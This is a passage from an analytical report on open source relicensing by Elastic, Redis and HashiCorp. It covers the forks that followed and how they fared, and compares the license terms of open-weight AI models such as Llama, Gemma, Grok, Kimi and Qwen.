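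A reader then posted the "never will" sentence in the comments. Riehle conceded that it made Elastic look worse, but wondered whether the company had lied or believed what it wrote.

### Could anyone enforce the assurances?

Companies' public statements sometimes have legal force. In the United States, the most promising argument for enforcing them is promissory estoppel. The plaintiff would have to show that the company made a clear promise and should have expected people to act on it, that the plaintiff did act on it, and that only enforcement could prevent an injustice. Courts can also limit the remedy. A judge would be more likely to award the plaintiff the cost of switching to another program than to order Elastic to publish version 7.11 under the Apache license.

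Elastic's and Redis's statements were clear enough to qualify as promises. Reasonable reliance would be harder to prove, because the Apache and BSD licenses contain no promise about later versions and a professional buyer is expected to know that. AWS would have had an especially weak case, because it wrote that it never offers a service based on an open source project unless it is ready to maintain the project itself, and that "Elastic has a right to change their license". A small company would have a stronger case if it had chosen Elasticsearch in 2019 because of the promise, kept the emails that proved this, and later paid to move.

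HashiCorp's contributors might instead claim a breach of contract, because the agreement they signed had a heading that said it would keep the projects open. Several LWN readers suggested this. One, proski, thought HashiCorp had kept the benefits of the agreement without fulfilling its side, but another reader, Funcan, answered that the terms clearly allowed other licenses. Funcan's argument is stronger because the assurance was in the introduction, the legal terms gave HashiCorp the right to sublicense contributions, and courts usually follow clear terms over an introduction. Contributors who gave their code away would also struggle to show that they had lost money.

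Riehle's question about honest belief matters most for a claim of fraud or deceptive advertising. A company that meant to keep its license when it promised to, and later changed its mind, broke its promise but did not misstate its intentions. Proving deception would require internal evidence, such as a plan to relicense that predated the assurance. No such evidence has surfaced about these companies.

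Another problem is that consumer-protection law mainly protects people who buy things for personal use, while most users of these programs are businesses and many paid nothing. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices more broadly, but individuals cannot sue under the statute it enforces.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried to enforce one of these assurances. One of the three companies, Elastic, filed the best-known lawsuit from the period, against Amazon. News reports and blog posts about the three license changes don't mention a suit over the promises, but most appeared within weeks of the announcements, and a small claim or private settlement could easily have gone unnoticed.

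A company could make its licensing promise more credible by writing a CLA that allows it to relicense contributions only under licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative. LWN readers pointed out that the company could still move the code to a permissive license and then build a closed product from it. Open Core Ventures' *HashiCorp switching to BSL shows a need for open charter companies* proposes writing the commitment into the company's charter. That would bind managers more firmly than a blog post, although shareholders can usually amend a charter. Riehle had earlier suggested a standard public pledge, but few vendors were interested.

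The OpenTF manifesto, which nearly 100 companies had signed by late August 2023, asked HashiCorp to return Terraform to an open source license and commit to keeping it there forever. Edge doubted that such a commitment would be worth much. New owners could disown it, and stockholders might object to HashiCorp making it.

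## Forks, revenue and the return to open source

No court is known to have penalized Elastic, Redis or HashiCorp for relicensing, so any harm they suffered was commercial. Contributors could leave, users could move to a fork, and the companies might not earn the extra revenue they hoped for.

### Who wrote the code before and after

Foster's 2024 study compared Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis with their forks, OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey. Foster collected the commits in each project's main GitHub repository and identified the contributors' employers.

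A script linked contributors to companies using the "Company" field in their GitHub profiles and their email domains. One commit from a company address was enough to make the link. When neither method worked, Foster searched LinkedIn and the web or asked people in the projects. This took so long that Foster did it only for regular contributors, meaning people with at least ten commits in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other four projects.

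The next table gives regular contributors' shares of all commits and all added lines of code. Most of the rest came from people below the threshold.

| Project and period | Commits by the company's staff | Commits by outsiders | Lines added by the company's staff | Lines added by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before | 92% | 1% | 96% | Under 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 91% | 1% | 96% | Under 1% |
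| Elasticsearch, 2023–24 | 95% | Under 1% | 95% | Under 1% |
| Terraform, year before | 82% | 1% | 93% | Under 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 91% | 1% | 90% | Under 1% |
| Redis, year before | 28% | 54% | 80% | 12% |
| Redis, six months after | 74% | None | 75% | None |

Elastic and HashiCorp had almost no regular outside contributors to lose when they changed their licenses. Elasticsearch had three in its last year under an open source license and two in the year after. Terraform had two in the year before its own license change and two in the year after.

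Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors after the license change. In the year before it, twelve outsiders from companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson made 319 commits, while six Redis employees made 164. In the six months after it, no outsider made five or more. A few made between one and three, probably to finish work they had already started. Redis employees committed more often, with 154 commits in those six months, but judging by the percentages, the project as a whole slowed by almost 30%, from about 590 commits in a year to about 210 in six months.

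The Redis figures also depend on the measure used. Outsiders made most of the commits, but employees added 80% of the lines, though Foster says a few very large changes inflated that figure. Similarly, two Google employees seem to have written 41% of the new lines in Valkey's first six months, but most of those lines came from two formatting changes. Neither measure covers planning, design or community work, and Foster looked only at each project's main repository. These limits would matter if the differences were small, but they can't explain why the number of regular contributors fell from twelve to zero.

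*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) found less disruption in a different group of projects. It examined Terraform, MongoDB, Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry for a year on either side of their license changes. Activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, and core outside contributors did not leave in large numbers. The researchers suggest that relicensing may stall a community's growth. Company employees made most of the commits to all four projects before the change, so the sample has no case like Redis, where outsiders did much of the work.

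### Who worked on the forks

Amazon forked Elasticsearch in April 2021 and owned the fork, OpenSearch, until September 2024, when it gave the project to the Linux Foundation. Seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the new lines in the first year. In Amazon's last year as owner, forty of its employees wrote 63%. Regular outside contributors wrote 11%, and one person at the hosting company Aiven wrote about three-quarters of that. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in its last year as open source later contributed to OpenSearch, including one who had moved from Elastic to Amazon in November 2020.

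In its first year, OpenTofu had 31 regular contributors from 11 organizations, none of whom had contributed to Terraform. Three companies, Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, wrote about 80% of the new lines of code. All three sell services for managing Terraform deployments that compete with HashiCorp's own, so Terraform's new license threatened their business.

Many Redis developers went on to work on Valkey. Of Valkey's 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 had worked on Redis before. Over the first year, the number of regular contributors rose to 52, from 13 companies, 22 of whom had worked on Redis, according to Foster's *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (2026).

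Older forks that lasted, such as LibreOffice and MariaDB, usually had developers from the original project. OpenSearch and OpenTofu suggest that companies can keep a fork going with developers who are almost entirely new to the code, if they pay enough of them.

Foster's 2026 talk also used GitHub stars (bookmarks) and the number of personal copies of each repository as a rough guide to usage. By that measure, people still use both the original projects and the forks, but the originals have lost some users, more so for Terraform and Redis than for Elasticsearch. This evidence is much weaker than the commit data, because starring a project takes almost no effort and is a poor indicator of what a company runs in production.

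### Did relicensing pay?

In *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), the analyst firm RedMonk looked for the financial benefit of changing a license. It found four companies to study that had both changed a license and published their accounts.

| Company | Went public | Changed its license | Market value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2017 | October 2018 | Rose enormously |
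| Elastic | October 2018 | January 2021 | Rose moderately |
| HashiCorp | December 2021 | August 2023 | Fell |
| Confluent | June 2021 | December 2018 | No earlier figures to compare |

RedMonk compared the four companies' revenue, market value and net income over time. Revenue rose after the license changes, but about as fast as it had before. Market values went in different directions, and none of the companies was profitable at the time. RedMonk found no clear link between leaving open source and becoming more valuable.

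The comparison can't show what would have happened if the companies had kept their licenses. If a company's revenue grew by 30% a year both before and after it relicensed, the new license may have achieved nothing, or it may have stopped cloud providers from cutting growth to 15%. RedMonk acknowledged this ("There's no time machine") and added that other business decisions and swings in the stock market also affected the figures.

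For three of the four companies, the sample also has little or no data from one side of the license change. Confluent had no public accounts from before its change, MongoDB had been public for only a year when it relicensed, and HashiCorp had relicensed only a year before RedMonk wrote. RedMonk disclosed that three of the four companies were its clients. It found no evidence of a financial benefit, but even a fairly large one could go undetected in this sample. Foster therefore went too far in citing the comparison as a sign that relicensing does not bring the financial benefits companies want.

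A company can also charge more without changing the license. In February 2024 Buoyant, which employed all the maintainers of the networking tool Linkerd, restricted its stable packaged releases to customers, though the source code stayed open. Eight months later Buoyant announced that it had doubled its recurring revenue, become profitable and used some of the money to hire more maintainers. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, point out that Linkerd was a foundation project at the time, so neither its license nor its foundation had prevented the change.

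This is only one company's account of its own success, but it is a more direct report of a financial gain than anything RedMonk found for relicensing. It also shows that a promise to keep a license, like Elastic's or Redis's, doesn't cover whether the company will publish finished packages or how soon it will publish the code.

Perforce kept the Apache license for Puppet, a tool for configuring servers, but slowed its public code releases, so the open version fell several releases behind the commercial one. In January 2025, users and consultants responded with a fork, OpenVox, much as they might have after a license change.

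### Elastic and Redis add the AGPL

On August 29, 2024, Elastic announced that it would offer Elasticsearch and Kibana under the AGPL as a third option alongside the Elastic License and the SSPL. That let Elastic call both programs open source again.

Banon, Elastic's co-founder, wrote that the 2021 license change had been painful but "it worked". He said that Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork, customers mostly no longer confused the two products, and AWS had named Elastic its partner of the year. He had always hoped, he wrote, to return to open source once enough time had passed. In response to the charge that Elastic was backtracking from a mistake, he argued that its actions in 2021 had changed the situation.

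This explanation fits Banon's earlier complaint about the Elasticsearch name, but the license may be only partly responsible, because Elastic and Amazon had also settled their trademark case. The explanation also doesn't account for the two and a half years between that settlement and the return to open source.

Redis returned to open source after about 13 months, when it released Redis 8 on May 1, 2025 with the AGPL as an additional license option. Its chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* that the move to the SSPL had "achieved our goal", because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community.

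The claim of success is harder to accept here than in Elastic's case. Trollope complained that cloud providers had profited without contributing in proportion. Foster's data cannot show what a fair contribution would have been, but in the year before the change, regular contributors from other companies, including Amazon, made almost twice as many commits as Redis's own staff. After the change, they contributed to Valkey instead. Amazon and Google now pay for database development, as Redis wanted, but the database they fund competes with Redis.

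Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of Redis, had rejoined the company in November 2024 and emphasized different points. He wrote that many people at Redis had preferred the AGPL to the SSPL all along, that the argument had continued after the company chose the SSPL, and that in practice the SSPL had "failed to be accepted by the community". He also badly wanted to release vector sets, a major new feature he had written, as open source, but he did not claim credit for the decision to return to open source.

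Neither Redis post names Valkey. RedMonk's *OSS* calls it implausible that the fork played no part in the company's discussions. That seems right, given how quickly Redis had lost its outside contributors, but nobody outside the company can say how much the fork influenced those discussions.

RedMonk also thought that commercial vendors were settling on the AGPL as a compromise. It is open source, but many large internet companies have banned its use internally for fear that its source-sharing requirement could apply to their own code. A vendor can therefore publish under the AGPL and sell a commercial license to companies whose lawyers won't accept it. RedMonk notes that this disappoints some people, who see the AGPL "being used effectively as a proprietary software license". Qt's owners and Artifex, the owner of Ghostscript, had long made money from the GPL in a similar way.

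The AGPL lets anyone sell hosted Elasticsearch or Redis if they publish their modifications, so it protects the vendors only to the extent that cloud providers are wary of it. RedMonk was unsure whether the license would deter Chinese cloud companies.

### What did not return

Neither company restored the permissive license it had promised to keep, so both promises still count as "broken". Banon's looser 2018 statement that Elastic would "remain an open source company" is true again after an interruption of more than three years.

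For many Redis users, the difference between the AGPL and the BSD license is small. A company that runs an unmodified copy of Redis behind its own website has no extra obligations under the AGPL. A firm that wants to build a modified Redis into a closed hosted product is worse off, because the BSD license let it keep its changes private.

Redis may copy Valkey's BSD code into Redis 8 as long as it keeps the copyright notices. Valkey can't copy Redis's AGPL code without accepting the AGPL's terms for the combined program, which would drive away some of the companies that pay for Valkey's development. Valkey therefore has to write its own versions of whatever Redis adds. The same is true of Elasticsearch and its fork, OpenSearch.

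Redis 8 includes search, JSON and time series features that the company had previously kept in a separate distribution under restrictive terms. Users who can accept the AGPL now get more open source software from Redis than they did just before the company relicensed in 2024.

The new terms still apply release by release, so either company could drop the AGPL from its next version. Banon's post ends with "Forever" and "Open Source" on either side of a heart, which gives users even less to rely on than the "never will" of 2018.

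### The forks in 2026

Valkey has grown fastest. Version 9.1, released on May 19, 2026, included work by more than eighty contributors, according to the Linux Foundation's *Valkey Enhances Efficiency, Security, and Modular Performance with 9.1 Release* (2026). Version 9.2 followed in November and cut traffic between copies of a database by up to 65%, according to Linuxiac's *Valkey 9.2 Released with Forkless Snapshots, Faster Sorted Sets* (2026).

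Valkey also maintains its older versions. Its website lists updates dated September 1, 2026, for the 9.x, 8.x and 7.x series. The 7.x series descends directly from Redis 7.2.4, the version Valkey started from, so users who refused the new Redis license in 2024 and wanted to change as little as possible could still get fixes two and a half years later.

More than ten hosted Valkey services exist, from providers including AWS, Google, Alibaba, Oracle, Tencent and DigitalOcean. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports that tens of thousands of AWS customers have moved hundreds of thousands of database clusters to Valkey. It also reports more than 225 contributors and over 1,500 submitted code changes in two years, roughly double Redis's pace. AWS sells Valkey and employs some of its leading developers, so it has an incentive to choose flattering measures, and in a count of code changes, a spelling correction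 counts as much as a new feature. Outsiders can check the list of rival providers more easily.

Cloud.gov, a hosting platform for US government agencies, is also replacing Redis with Valkey and has told customers on its existing service to migrate by January 15, 2027, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026). Cloud.gov chose to switch even though Redis had returned to an open source license in 2025.

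Valkey's main difficulty is now reviewing the code it receives. At the project's conference in October, a maintainer said that contributors had proposed about twice as many changes in 2026, containing three times as many lines, because AI tools had made code much quicker to write. The project's response, described in *ValkeyConf 2026* (Pham, 2026), is to automate checks for routine problems and give reviewers outside the core group more responsibility. The maintainer accepted that shared control is slower than control by one company, but argued that relying on one company creates a single point of failure.

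OpenTofu joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in April 2025. According to TurboGeek's *OpenTofu vs Terraform in 2026*, its registry offers more than 3,900 providers, the plug-ins that connect it to cloud services. Futuriom's *Fidelity Ditches Terraform for OpenTofu* (2025) reports that the investment company Fidelity has made OpenTofu its default in place of Terraform. Fidelity uses the two tools to manage about four million cloud resources for more than 2,000 applications, so this was a serious test of whether a large user could switch.

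IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp on February 27, 2025, and has kept Terraform under the Business Source License, according to Scalr's *OpenTofu vs Terraform*. IBM is still investing in Terraform, and in October 2026 it announced a built-in system for writing and enforcing rules about what Terraform may create, aimed partly at companies that let AI agents manage their servers (Chen (2026), *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*). But HashiCorp ended the free tier of its hosted version in March 2026, according to env0's *OpenTofu vs Terraform*, which promotes a competing service.

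Terraform and OpenTofu are also diverging. By March 2026 Terraform had reached version 1.14 and OpenTofu version 1.11, each on its own schedule. OpenTofu will not run a configuration that requires Terraform 1.14 or later until someone edits the requirement. That edit takes a minute, but replacing a feature that only one of the programs has could take much longer, so switching is likely to take more work over time.

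### When a fork puts pressure on a company

Forks like these are rare. Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open source to other licenses since 2018, and found only five lasting forks. Besides the three in the study, these were OpenSearch Dashboards, a fork of Kibana, and OpenBao, a Linux Foundation fork of HashiCorp's password and key manager, Vault. All five followed license changes by the same three companies.

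All 18 projects left a last open version that anyone could legally continue, so the right to fork can't explain why the five differ from the rest. Popularity explains part of the difference. HashiCorp relicensed eight products on the same day and on the same terms, but Foster found lasting forks of only two, Terraform and Vault. A fork of a less popular program has fewer users to share the work and fewer customers to pay for it.

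Money seems to matter at least as much. Redis had a second fork, Redict, which Drew DeVault started in 2024 from the same open code as Valkey and which could recruit from the same unhappy users. Valkey had developers employed by Amazon, Google, Ericsson and others. Redict depended on building a community, and it closed in November 2026 because it had failed to build one that could last, as Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reports. Krčmář's *Redict končí, jeho autor doporučuje přejít na Valkey* reports that DeVault advised Redict's users to move to Valkey. Users followed the fork with the paid developers, but Valkey's success was one of the reasons Redict closed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money.

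A lasting fork also requires companies with money to want the code. MongoDB was popular and Amazon was eager to sell something like it, yet nobody established a lasting fork when MongoDB left the AGPL in 2018. RedMonk argues that the AGPL had already kept AWS away from MongoDB's code, which is why AWS's DocumentDB contains none of it. By contrast, rivals were happy to work with the licenses on the last open versions of Elasticsearch, Redis and Terraform.

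Even a strong fork does not guarantee that the company will return to open source. Redis added an open source license 13 months after Valkey appeared, and Elastic added one more than three years after OpenSearch appeared. HashiCorp has not done so, although OpenTofu is more than three years old. One plausible reason is that HashiCorp lost almost no contributors and had already written nearly all of Terraform itself, so it lost some users to the fork but little of its development. But Elastic was in much the same position and did return, and three cases are too few to settle the question.

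Sometimes a company backs down before anyone needs to fork its software. In 2019 the maintainer of Caddy, a web server, tried to require commercial licenses for the official ready-made copies, but reversed the decision within months after users protested. *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026), a review of eight years of such disputes, describes user protest as a weaker safeguard than a foundation because it depends on how the maintainer responds.

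Foster and Germonprez advise organizations that want to avoid these disputes to prefer projects without a contributor license agreement (CLA) and projects in neutral foundations whose leaders work for several different employers. The advice about CLAs would not have helped Redis users, since Redis had no CLA until the day it changed its license. The diversity of employers did not prevent that change, but it helped users by allowing people who already knew the code to start Valkey eight days later.

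The move to the AGPL may make future forks harder to fund. If Redis withdrew its open source option again, anyone could continue from the last AGPL version, including its vector sets, but the cloud providers that fund Valkey would probably avoid that code. Redis users would still have Valkey, but a program that has always been under the AGPL has no earlier permissive version to fork, and its users might not find anyone willing to fund a fork of the AGPL code.

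## What the licenses of open AI models fix and what they leave open

Valkey's developers could continue from an old version of Redis because the company could not take back that version's license. AI developers also publish models that others can keep and build on, but their licenses vary much more in how secure they make users' rights.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are publicly available to download, whatever its license permits. A person with suitable hardware can run the model from these weights without the developer's help. Some developers publish weights under ordinary open source licenses. Others write their own terms, which may exclude large companies, forbid certain uses or let the developer end a user's rights.

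### Five licenses compared

The next table covers Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma models before Gemma 4, Grok 2.5 from Elon Musk's xAI, Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and any model under a plain Apache 2.0 license. OpenAI's gpt-oss models belong in the last column. DeepSeek's R1 is under the MIT license, which is about as permissive but doesn't mention revocation.

| | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | Grok 2.5 | Kimi K3 | Apache 2.0 |
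|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed within a use policy | Allowed within a use policy | Allowed within a use policy | Allowed, with conditions for larger firms | Allowed |
| Size threshold | 700 million monthly users, counted once | None | None | $20 million in revenue over any 12 months, for firms that sell model access | None |
| Training other models | Allowed, but published ones need "Llama" in their names | Allowed, but models that imitate Gemma fall under its terms | General-purpose models barred | No limit | No limit |
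| How rights end | Meta may end them after a breach | Google may end them after a breach | Automatically after a breach, and the license is "revocable" | No clause | Copyright license irrevocable, but patent rights end for users who sue over patents |
| Rules kept on another web page | Use policy | Use policy | Use policy | None | None |

### Which companies need permission

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires a company to ask Meta for a license, which Meta may refuse, if the company's products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 4 came out. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so only the March 2025 count matters. A company that had 600 million users then and has 800 million now may go on using Llama 4, but it would need Meta's permission to use a new model released today on the same terms.

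The license for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* is based on the MIT license but adds conditions for companies that sell access to language models. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months. A hosting firm with revenue of $15 million can therefore offer K3 without an agreement now but will need one if its revenue grows past $20 million. This requirement has no expiry date, and the license doesn't require Moonshot to grant an agreement or limit what it may charge for one.

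The $20 million threshold counts all the company's revenue, not just revenue from K3. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. On July 27, 2026, Willison (2026) found seven providers selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at the same price as Moonshot. The matching prices might mean Moonshot influences what its partners charge, but similar running costs could also explain them.

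Read literally, the clause also affects companies that don't host K3 for anyone. For example, an accounting software firm with $50 million in annual revenue may build K3 into its product without an agreement, because the license doesn't treat a model embedded in specific features as a model service. But if the firm also sells customers direct access to some other language model, it needs an agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose, including the accounting product. Purely internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot or a host Moonshot has certified.

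Moonshot's second, milder condition requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

### Training other models

Distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one, lets a developer cheaply copy some of the existing model's abilities. Some licenses restrict it.

Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma counts as a "Model Derivative" and falls under the same terms. The output itself is not a Model Derivative, and Google claims no rights in it, so a company may publish a collection of text that Gemma generated. If the company uses that text to train a model to imitate Gemma, it must pass Google's use restrictions on to anyone who receives the new model, and must delete the model if Google ends the company's license.

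The November 4 version of the Grok license (xAI, 2025) is stricter but contradicts itself. One section forbids using Grok or its output to train any general-purpose AI model, except for fine-tuning Grok itself. Another states that the agreement does not restrict any use of the output. Courts tend to prefer a specific rule to a general one, which favors xAI, but also to read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which favors the user.

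### Use policies that can change

The Llama, Gemma and Grok licenses each require users to follow a use policy that the developer keeps on a separate web page and can edit at any time. It is less clear whether an edit binds someone who already has the model.

In contract law, a reference to another document generally means that document as it stood when the parties agreed, unless the contract provides otherwise. Google's terms give this reading some support, because Google describes them as the whole agreement "as of the date of acceptance". But any use of Gemma also counts as acceptance under the terms, so Google could argue that someone who runs the model after a policy edit has accepted the new policy.

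A user who relies on the old policy also has to prove what it contained. That may be difficult with Llama, because the licenses for Llama 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 4 refer to policies on four different Meta websites. Users can avoid the problem by saving a dated copy of the policy with the weights.

Developers have also edited the licenses themselves. When Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, the terms required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma." Willison (2024) disliked this clause because a main reason to run your own copy of a model is that nobody can update it and break prompts you have carefully tested. The current terms, last modified on April 1, 2026, state only that Google may update Gemma.

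That edit favored users, but it could leave someone with two conflicting sets of terms. Anyone who passes on a copy of Gemma must include both the agreement and a notice pointing to Google's web page. Someone who received the model in 2024 may therefore have the old agreement and a link to the new one.

xAI's text is also newer than the model it covers. Grok 2.5 came out in August 2025, more than two months before the date on the current license. Nothing in that license gives xAI the power to change the terms for existing users, so people who accepted an earlier text have a good argument that it still governs their copies.

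### Deleting a model you already have

No developer can recall weights from a user's own computer. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, and whoever has the files can run the model without contacting Moonshot. Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do so on a machine that isn't connected to its services.

A license can still make it unlawful to keep using the files. If a user breaches any of the Gemma terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and any models derived from it. Llama users must also delete the model if Meta ends their license for a breach. A Grok user's rights end immediately on a breach, without any decision by xAI.

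Someone who runs a model at home could ignore such a termination with little risk of being caught. A company that sells a product built on the model is much easier to catch. Its customers may ask for proof of its rights, and xAI requires products that include Grok to display the words "Powered by xAI".

Another weakness of the Grok license is that it calls the permission it grants "revocable". Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) reported this within days of the release. The license doesn't specify what grounds xAI would need or how much notice it would give. Lawyers have argued that MIT and GPL licenses are hard to revoke because the user has a contract that doesn't allow it, but a Grok user's contract apparently does.

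A business that had relied on Grok could claim promissory estoppel, but a judge might doubt that it was reasonable to rely on a license marked revocable. Even if it won, the business would probably recover little, because the license limits xAI's total liability to $100 as far as the law allows.

Grok users also lose their rights if they take part in a lawsuit alleging that the model infringes a copyright or patent, whoever the defendant is. The only exception is for users who were sued first. A newspaper that used Grok 2.5 would have to give it up before suing xAI for copyright infringement by the model itself.

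Kimi K3's license has no termination clause and doesn't mention revocation. Users who meet its conditions can make the same arguments against revocation as users of MIT-licensed software. Users of Apache 2.0 software don't need those arguments, because that license expressly makes the copyright grant irrevocable.

### Does copyright cover weights?

All these licenses depend on the developer having rights to license. That is uncertain, because the law does not appear to have settled whether copyright covers model weights.

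In the United States, copyright requires a human author. Model weights may not qualify, because an automated process calculates them from the training data and nobody at Meta or Moonshot chooses the individual numbers. A developer could reply that its staff made creative choices about the data and the model's design, or that weights are part of a computer program and deserve the same protection. The xAI and Moonshot licenses contain copyright notices, but claiming a copyright does not create one.

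Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Google's terms for Gemma are fairly well suited to this. They apply no matter where the user got the model, they treat use as agreement, and they require anyone who passes the model on to include the restrictions in their own agreement with the recipient. But if someone shares the files without the terms, the recipient could argue that they never agreed to them.

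Moonshot's license is easier to challenge because it is written as a permission with conditions. A cloud provider might claim that it can host K3 without permission, so the conditions don't apply. This would be risky for a large company because the K3 release also includes code, which copyright does cover, and a court could decide that the provider had accepted the license as a contract.

Whether copyright covers model weights hardly matters to users of an Apache-licensed model. The license gives them permanent permission to use the weights if copyright applies, and they need no permission if it doesn't.

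### From Llama to Muse

Like software licenses, model licenses apply to what the developer has already published. Meta has changed its terms repeatedly between generations:

| Model | Release | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | Research only |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Commercial use below 700 million users, no use to improve other language models |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | The same two limits |
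| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | User limit kept, ban on improving other models dropped |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | User limit kept |
| Muse Spark | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Muse Model License |

The early changes mostly gave users more freedom. Llama 1 barred commercial use, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, and Llama 2 allowed it for all but the largest companies. The Llama 2 license barred using the model or its output to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family. Meta kept an equivalent rule for Llama 3 and dropped it for Llama 3.1. Developers could then use Llama or its output to train other models, but had to begin the names of any they published with "Llama".

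About a year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark without weights. It was the company's first model in that time, according to *Life After Llama*, and people could use it only through Meta's own apps or, for selected partners, a preview of its programming interface. Everyone who had Llama 4 kept their rights to it but could not download its successor.

Meta returned to publishing weights within months. On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run locally, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, 2026). Apache 2.0 is freer than any Llama license because it has no user limit or use policy.

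The much larger Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the license has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its representative Alexandr Wang cited security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

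Meta now has three kinds of terms for its models, depending on their size. Its small model is under an open source license, a larger one is under Meta's own license, and the strongest is closed.

### Alibaba opens its flagship once

Alibaba has published more models than Meta. It counts more than 460 in its Qwen family, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. But it has usually not published its strongest models, which it calls Max. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the top Qwen models had been closed since late 2025.

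Qwen3.8-Max was an exception. Alibaba unveiled it on August 2, 2026, and published weights for it and a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, within a week, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The smaller model is under Apache 2.0, while Qwen3.8-Max has a more restrictive license. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, wrote on the Qwen3.8-Max download page that this was the first open release of a Max-class model.

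Alibaba's paying customers got features that the public did not. The downloadable version handles only text and always reasons before it answers. The version on Alibaba's service can also read images, can skip the reasoning and comes with built-in tools. By default it accepts a million tokens (pieces of text), about four times as many as the downloadable version handles without adjustment.

Alibaba returned to closed weights for its flagship after one generation. It launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, 2026, without releasing the weights, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). The article contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but by Qwen's own account the open Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. In its announcement, Alibaba promised to open only smaller Qwen4 models and did not mention releasing the Max weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로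 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

This fits the label "withdrawn for future versions". Anyone may keep using the Qwen3.8 weights under the license that came with them, and Alibaba could still publish the Qwen4-Max weights later.

However, old weights are a weaker safeguard than old code. Valkey's developers could read Redis's old code, repair it and add features. People with the Qwen3.8 weights can train the model further, but to build a true successor they would need training data they don't have and far more computing power than most companies can afford.

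### Google loosens its terms while xAI and Moonshot tighten theirs

In 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a freer license than its earlier terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) said developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", which Google had previously imposed. The new license has no use policy and no clause letting Google order users to delete the model.

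Google kept its old terms for every earlier Gemma model on its list, so a company that has fine-tuned Gemma 3 must either keep following them or redo the work on Gemma 4. Google could have offered the earlier models under both the old and new licenses, as many software projects did when version 3 of the GPL appeared.

xAI went the other way. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, the license shown at the top of the page where xAIOrg (2024), in *Update README.md*, proposed an edit. Grok 2.5 arrived 17 months later with the revocable license and the ban on training other models. A user who values secure rights may therefore prefer the older and weaker model.

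Moonshot tightened its terms over about a year. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under what it called a modified MIT license, and described the rule about displaying the model's name on very large products as the "only modification". K3's license kept that rule and added the one for companies that sell model access. Willison noted that the new license is no longer called a modified MIT license, and he credited Moonshot for describing K3 as "open weight" rather than open source.

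None of these changes took away rights that users already had. A hosting company that finds K3's terms too strict can still offer K2, whatever its revenue.

### Limits that never expire

The Llama, Gemma, Grok and Kimi licenses have no conversion date, so their restrictions last as long as the licenses do, unless the developer decides to lift them. Under the Business Source License, a restriction on a program lasts four years at most.

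A conversion date would have to come much sooner for a model than for a database to be as useful, because models go out of date faster. On DeepSWE 1.1, a test of programming ability, Alibaba reported scores of 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max, 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and 75.7 for Qwen4-Max in November. Alibaba may have run the tests somewhat differently each time, but that probably doesn't explain such large gains. After a four-year delay, a flagship model would be many generations out of date.

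For the same reason, a developer would give up little by promising to open a model after two or three years. The first Gemma models came out in February 2024. With the two-year delay of the Functional Source License, they would have become Apache-licensed in February 2026. They are still under Google's restrictive terms, although anyone can download the newer Gemma 4 without those terms.

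## Dated promises to publish AI models and code

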